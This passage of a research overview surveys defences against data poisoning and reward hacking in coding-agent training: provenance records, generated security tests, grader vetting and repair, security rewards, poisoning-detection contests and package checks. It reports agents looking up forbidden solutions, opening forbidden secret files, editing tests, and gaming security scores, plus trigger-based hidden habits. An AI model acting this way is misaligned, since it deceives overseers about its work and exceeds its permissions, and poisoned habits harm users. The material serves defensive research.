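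Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, recommends a tamper-proof record of everything that goes into training. A company could use it to filter data before training and to guide an investigation afterwards. However, the record doesn't show whether a change was safe. In the XZ case, it would have listed a committer the project trusted.

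Someone still has to review the changes, and spending five minutes on each of SWE-Universe's 807,693 environments would take about 67,000 hours. A builder could reserve human review for changes that remove a check, add a dependency or come from a new contributor, and have a model sort the rest. Nobody appears to have measured how many hostile changes such a review would catch.

### Strengthening graders before training

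A project's own tests seldom include attacks, so task builders can add tests that do. In *AuraForge*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) build their tasks like those in SusVibes, from features that had a vulnerability maintainers later fixed. A language model identifies an effect that must never occur, then writes security tests that try to cause it in several ways. For example, a test for injected scripts checks that no script reaches the page in runnable form, whatever method the code uses to prevent it.

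The team keeps a set of tests only if it runs without errors on both the vulnerable and the repaired version, and at least one test fails on the first and passes on the second. The agent never has access to these tests, which are added to a fresh container after the agent has finished. The grader discards any changes the agent made to files that the tests use.

The method produced 679 tasks from 344 repositories. Where people had already written security tests, the new test sets contained about three times as many tests as the human-written sets and were 83 percent less likely to reject a secure solution. When a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with the new tests, the share of tasks on which it met the security standard rose by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 4.4 points when it trained with the human-written tests. The functional gains were much larger, at 19.7 and 14.9 points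 respectively. The method needs a known vulnerability and its fix, so it can't produce a validated test for a flaw that nobody has noticed.

Even with good tests, an agent may look up the answer instead of working it out. Wang and colleagues examined 5,174 attempts at SusVibes tasks in which agents could read the project's history and use the network. The prompt forbade looking up the original solution, but agents found and used it in 16 percent of attempts, and one model did so in up to 40 percent. Hiding only the commits that contained the answer did not stop this, so the team deleted the whole history from each task. *One to More, More to One* (2026) describes a less drastic clean-up that keeps older version tags, because some projects need them to build, and discards any attempt where the clean-up failed.

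Preventing an agent from looking up a merged fix stops it from copying the fix along with any flaw in it. But deleting the repository's history to prevent lookups also removes the record of who made each change, so the builder has to keep that record elsewhere.

Builders can test a grader before using it. *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026) requires each grader to give full marks to two honest solutions and none to a set of scripted cheats. Cheats discovered later are added to the set. The grader also reads a signed record of the agent's commands, network requests and access to forbidden files. The agent can't alter this record.

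In one of Ghosh's tasks, three Claude models had to replace a leaked credential without opening other services' secrets. They opened a forbidden file in 11 of 24 attempts, each time by searching the whole repository for the leaked key. Ghosh's method caught this, but a grader that checked only the final state would have missed it. When the instructions repeated the rule at that step, the models never broke it in 24 attempts. The method requires someone to write each rule in advance, and the public release contains only three tasks.

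Some developers have published how they vet their training environments. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a "hack agent" that searches for leaked solutions and exploitable weaknesses. Xiaomi's developers fixed what it found and reran it until it found no successful exploit in any environment. *IQuest-Q1* (2026), a report on a model for command-line work, describes cleaning the environments, restricting access during attempts and auditing the recorded sessions. The model's developers based the restrictions on cheating they had observed.

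A hack agent that finds no way to cheat may not be capable enough to find one. In Rajan's audit, a newer model found more than twice as many ways to cheat as an older one. These measures also target cheating by the agent being trained, so all of them could miss an unsafe fix that the maintainers merged. Such a fix is not a leak, and it passes the project's tests without cheating.

### Repairing graders during training

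A search before training can miss weaknesses that an agent discovers only as it improves. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues at Tencent (2026) therefore repair graders during training.

When an attempt passes, automatic detectors look for signs of cheating, such as edited tests or code that works only when it can read stored answers. The attempt keeps its score, so the agent gains nothing by disguising what it did. A larger Qwen model then writes a repair for the environment. The system accepts the repair only if it leaves the assignment and existing tests intact, makes the suspicious attempt fail, and still lets the reference fix and earlier honest attempts pass. It then applies the same repair to environments built similarly.

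The team compared this with other responses on 256 small Python projects that had known weaknesses. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already seen 3,000 examples of cheating, so the rates are not estimates for ordinary training. The last column gives the share of new tasks that the trained model solved without cheating at least once in eight tries.

| Response to suspected cheating | Attempts that cheated during training | New tasks solved honestly |
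|---|---|---|
| None | 36.90% | 21.67% |
| Remove the task | 44.62% | 21.67% |
| Give the attempt no reward | 0.14% | 38.33% |
| Leave the attempt out of the update | 0.23% | 40.00% |
| Repair each grader before training | 37.19% | 20.83% |
| Repair before training and copy to similar graders | 0.05% | 41.67% |
| Repair during training and copy to similar graders | 0.06% | 46.67% |

Removing suspect tasks failed because false alarms accumulated until only five of the 256 tasks remained. Withholding rewards stopped the cheating but also penalized valid solutions that ran slowly. Repairing projects before training fixed only nine until the team copied the repairs to similar projects, which brought the total to 192. Repairing them during training fixed all 256 and took about half an hour of GPU time.

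Repairing the graders was much less effective when it began after a model had already learned to cheat. Cheating on the training tasks fell to zero within two updates, but the model still cheated in 86 percent of attempts on new tasks with unrepaired graders.

The system can also strengthen tests that check too little. It runs several passing solutions on new inputs, then adds a test for an input on which their outputs differ. On 32 tasks with only two or three test cases each, this reduced cheating from 22.3 to 2.1 percent.

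The new tests take their expected answers from the reference fix, so they could treat an unsafe merged fix as correct. If the maintainers had dropped an input check, for example, the system would reject any repair whose answers differed because it kept the check. Lu and colleagues did not test security. Their model also answered each task in a single turn, so the results may not carry over to agents that work through long sessions.

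### Rewarding security itself

A developer can also reward secure code directly, without writing a security test for each task. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, used a static analyser called Bandit to score the programs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model:

reward = 0.6 × functional score + 0.4 × security score

The security score had no measurable effect in the pilot of 20 prompts, because Bandit found no problems in any program, even before reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence that the programs were secure, since only 45 percent of the starting model's programs were valid Python, yet all of its programs counted as secure. Under this formula, a program that can't run still scores 0.4.

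*PurpCode* (2025) reports a more serious version of this problem, in which models learned that writing no code always counted as secure. The researchers changed the reward so that only secure code earned full marks and a refusal earned 0.8. If vulnerable code earns nothing, a model that writes secure code less than 80 percent of the time would score higher on these tasks by refusing, so other rewards are needed to keep the model useful.

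Many analysers also need code that compiles. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) replaces the analyser with a model that works out what the code does, lists the weaknesses it might have and checks for each one. The researchers give this model the kind of weakness each training prompt was designed to bring out. An ordinary bug report has no such label, so the method would need another way to choose which weaknesses to check for.

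With any of these scores, the agent may learn to raise the score instead of writing safer code. Le and colleagues saw this happen in training. They also found the same gap between score and safety without training, when GPT-5.4-mini revised its programs over five rounds with feedback from one of four checkers. The table compares the rise in programs that each checker rated secure with the change in programs that passed independent tests of both function and security.

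| Checker | Rise the checker reported | Change on independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Runs attacks and judges the results | 33.3 points | +25.2 points |
| Static analyser | 5.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Language model that reads the code | 16.0 points | 0 |
| Language model that writes security tests | 11.8 points | −1.7 points |

The most effective checker, FALCON, runs attacks on the program and judges what happens, which is easier than predicting the program's behaviour from its source code. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 correctly judged 61 percent of cases from the code and 88 percent from a record of what the code did when it ran. In the same test, the static analyser CodeQL missed most of the insecure cases and raised false alarms on 18 percent of the secure ones.

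FALCON can also miss flaws. When Le and colleagues use it as a training reward, a program counts as secure unless an attack produces a clear violation, so the agent is not penalised for a weakness that no attack exposes. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adding either an analyser or a learned scorer to FALCON raised the share of secure, working programs from about 69 percent to between 71 and 77 percent. Combining the analyser and the scorer without FALCON gave 56.9 percent.

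### Testing the trained agent

A security benchmark can reveal whether an agent has learned to satisfy its grader, as long as the developer kept the benchmark out of training. It works best for detecting general carelessness, because an agent that leaves out a check in a fifth of its work will probably do so many times in the 186 tasks of the SusVibes benchmark.

Coding agents make ordinary security mistakes so often that a planted habit could go unnoticed. With the agent program OpenCode, GPT-5.4 met the functional standard on 93 percent of SusVibes tasks and the security standard on only 28 percent. To find out whether suspect data had made an agent worse, a developer would need to compare it with a similar agent trained without that data.

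Benchmarks are much less likely to find a habit that depends on a trigger. If one task in 10,000 contains the trigger, a random set of 186 tasks has less than a 2 percent chance of including it. A 50 percent chance would require about 6,900 tasks. The classifier that detected Anthropic's sleeper agents from their internal activity looked for signs that a model was about to misbehave, so the trigger still had to appear.

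Forethought proposes contests to test how well such defences work. One team trains a model with a hidden habit, and the other tries to detect it. The poisoning team wins if its model escapes detection and misbehaves in use. Each team's methods stay fixed while the other team improves its own. The organizers would measure how reliably the defenders detect or remove hidden habits, how often they raise false alarms, and how much ability the model loses. They would also check whether the defences work against new attacks.

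Each contest would give the defenders different advantages. These might include a complete record of the training data, extra computing power, the chance to train the model after the poisoners have finished, and knowledge of what kind of behaviour to look for, such as insecure code. Comparing the results would show which advantages matter most. If defenders could win only with a complete data record, companies would need to start building one early.

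Forethought expects that testing the finished model without tracking its data will eventually prove inadequate. In January 2026 it suspected that leading AI companies were doing roughly this, though it was guessing from the outside. The contests it describes are only proposals. Its note mainly concerns secret loyalties in much more capable models, but a contest over insecure code would be easier to run because organizers could score it with security tests.

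### Limiting what an agent can install

Checks on packages can protect a user even when an agent has learned a bad habit. The simplest check looks up whether a package exists in the registry, but it also accepts a name the agent invented if an attacker has registered it.

In half of the cases that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged, the package name was already on PyPI, so an existence check would have approved it, though some of these names may belong to legitimate projects. Their classifier used ten features, but a simple rule using only the number of listed maintainers and a link to GitHub worked just as well.

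Such a rule wrongly flags many new packages from honest developers. An attacker could also make a package's details look more convincing, which Raj and Sahu did not test.

*PackMonitor* acts earlier, by blocking unlisted package names as the model writes an installation command. With the full PyPI list, it reduced invented names to zero in five models from 2023 and 2024. Answers took 7% to 28% longer, and scores on a standard coding test did not change. The model may still choose the wrong real package. The tests covered only Python installation commands in chat answers, but a coding agent can also add a package by editing a dependency file.

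Other methods only lower the risk. Djire, Barr and colleagues tested seven of them on eight small open models in four programming languages (*Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Giving the model retrieved package information reduced the rate of invented package names in 18 of the 32 combinations of model and language. When prompts contained made-up package names, the rates rose by as much as 45 percentage points. With those prompts, retrieval and asking the model to check its own answer worked better than changing how it selects each word.

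Agent programs can also run a hook, a check that can block an action before it happens. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) built a hook that inspects changes to a project's dependency files. It rejects packages that do not exist and versions older than the latest release, then returns a message listing what the agent should correct. Without the hook, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29 percent of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39 percent. With the hook, when the models first chose an outdated version, Claude ended on the latest release in 93 percent of runs and DeepSeek in 96 percent.

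Each correction requires the agent to try again. In 11 runs, DeepSeek also treated the hook's message as a possible attack, and sometimes ignored it. The hook missed two outdated dependencies because it didn't read the part of the file that listed them.

The hook accepts any registered package at its latest release, including an attacker's. Its rule could have steered agents towards the malicious versions of axios during the three hours they were available. Waiting a few days before accepting a new release would have avoided those versions, but it also delays security fixes.

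Other tools check packages at installation. Sharma and colleagues note that Socket Firewall and Aikido Safe Chain block packages listed in malware databases, so they can stop known attacks but not new ones. The researchers also describe a hook by Bagmar and Saraf that rejects misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known-vulnerable packages. The hook caught 10 of 11 attack scenarios, but it checks only installation commands, not dependency files.

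The strictest option is to let the agent install only packages and versions that someone has approved. This would block an attacker's new package, whether a model invented its name or training taught the agent to prefer it. But every new package or update then needs a review, which slows development, and a reviewer can still miss a backdoor like the one in XZ.

### One merged fix through all five checks

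Suppose a popular web project rejects uploaded files with accented names. A contributor fixes this by removing an input check, and adds a new package to handle the names. The tests pass, the maintainers merge the change, and a builder turns it into a training task.

The repository passes the popularity filter. A reviewer might notice the missing check or question the new package. Without a review, the record of where the change came from is useful only after someone discovers the problem.

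The unsafe fix passes the project's tests, and a hack agent finds nothing to report because the grader works as intended. A security test would catch the missing check, but AuraForge could produce such a test only if someone had already found and repaired the vulnerability. Tencent's system would treat the merged fix as correct.

A security reward could discourage the agent from removing the check if a scanner detects the flaw or FALCON triggers it with an attack. If neither does, the unsafe fix receives the full score.

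A security benchmark run after training could show that the agent often leaves out such checks. But a single training task among thousands would probably have too little effect to notice, and a habit tied to a rare trigger would probably not appear in the test.

When the agent later tries to install the same package in a user's project, the package passes an existence check, and a malware database stops it only if someone has reported it. An approved list blocks it unless a reviewer has added it. None of these checks would detect missing input validation in the agent's own code, so that code needs a separate security test before anyone uses it. When agents used FALCON to test and revise their patches on SusVibes, the share of tasks that met the security standard rose by 3 to 5 percentage points, reaching about 25 percent for the best model.
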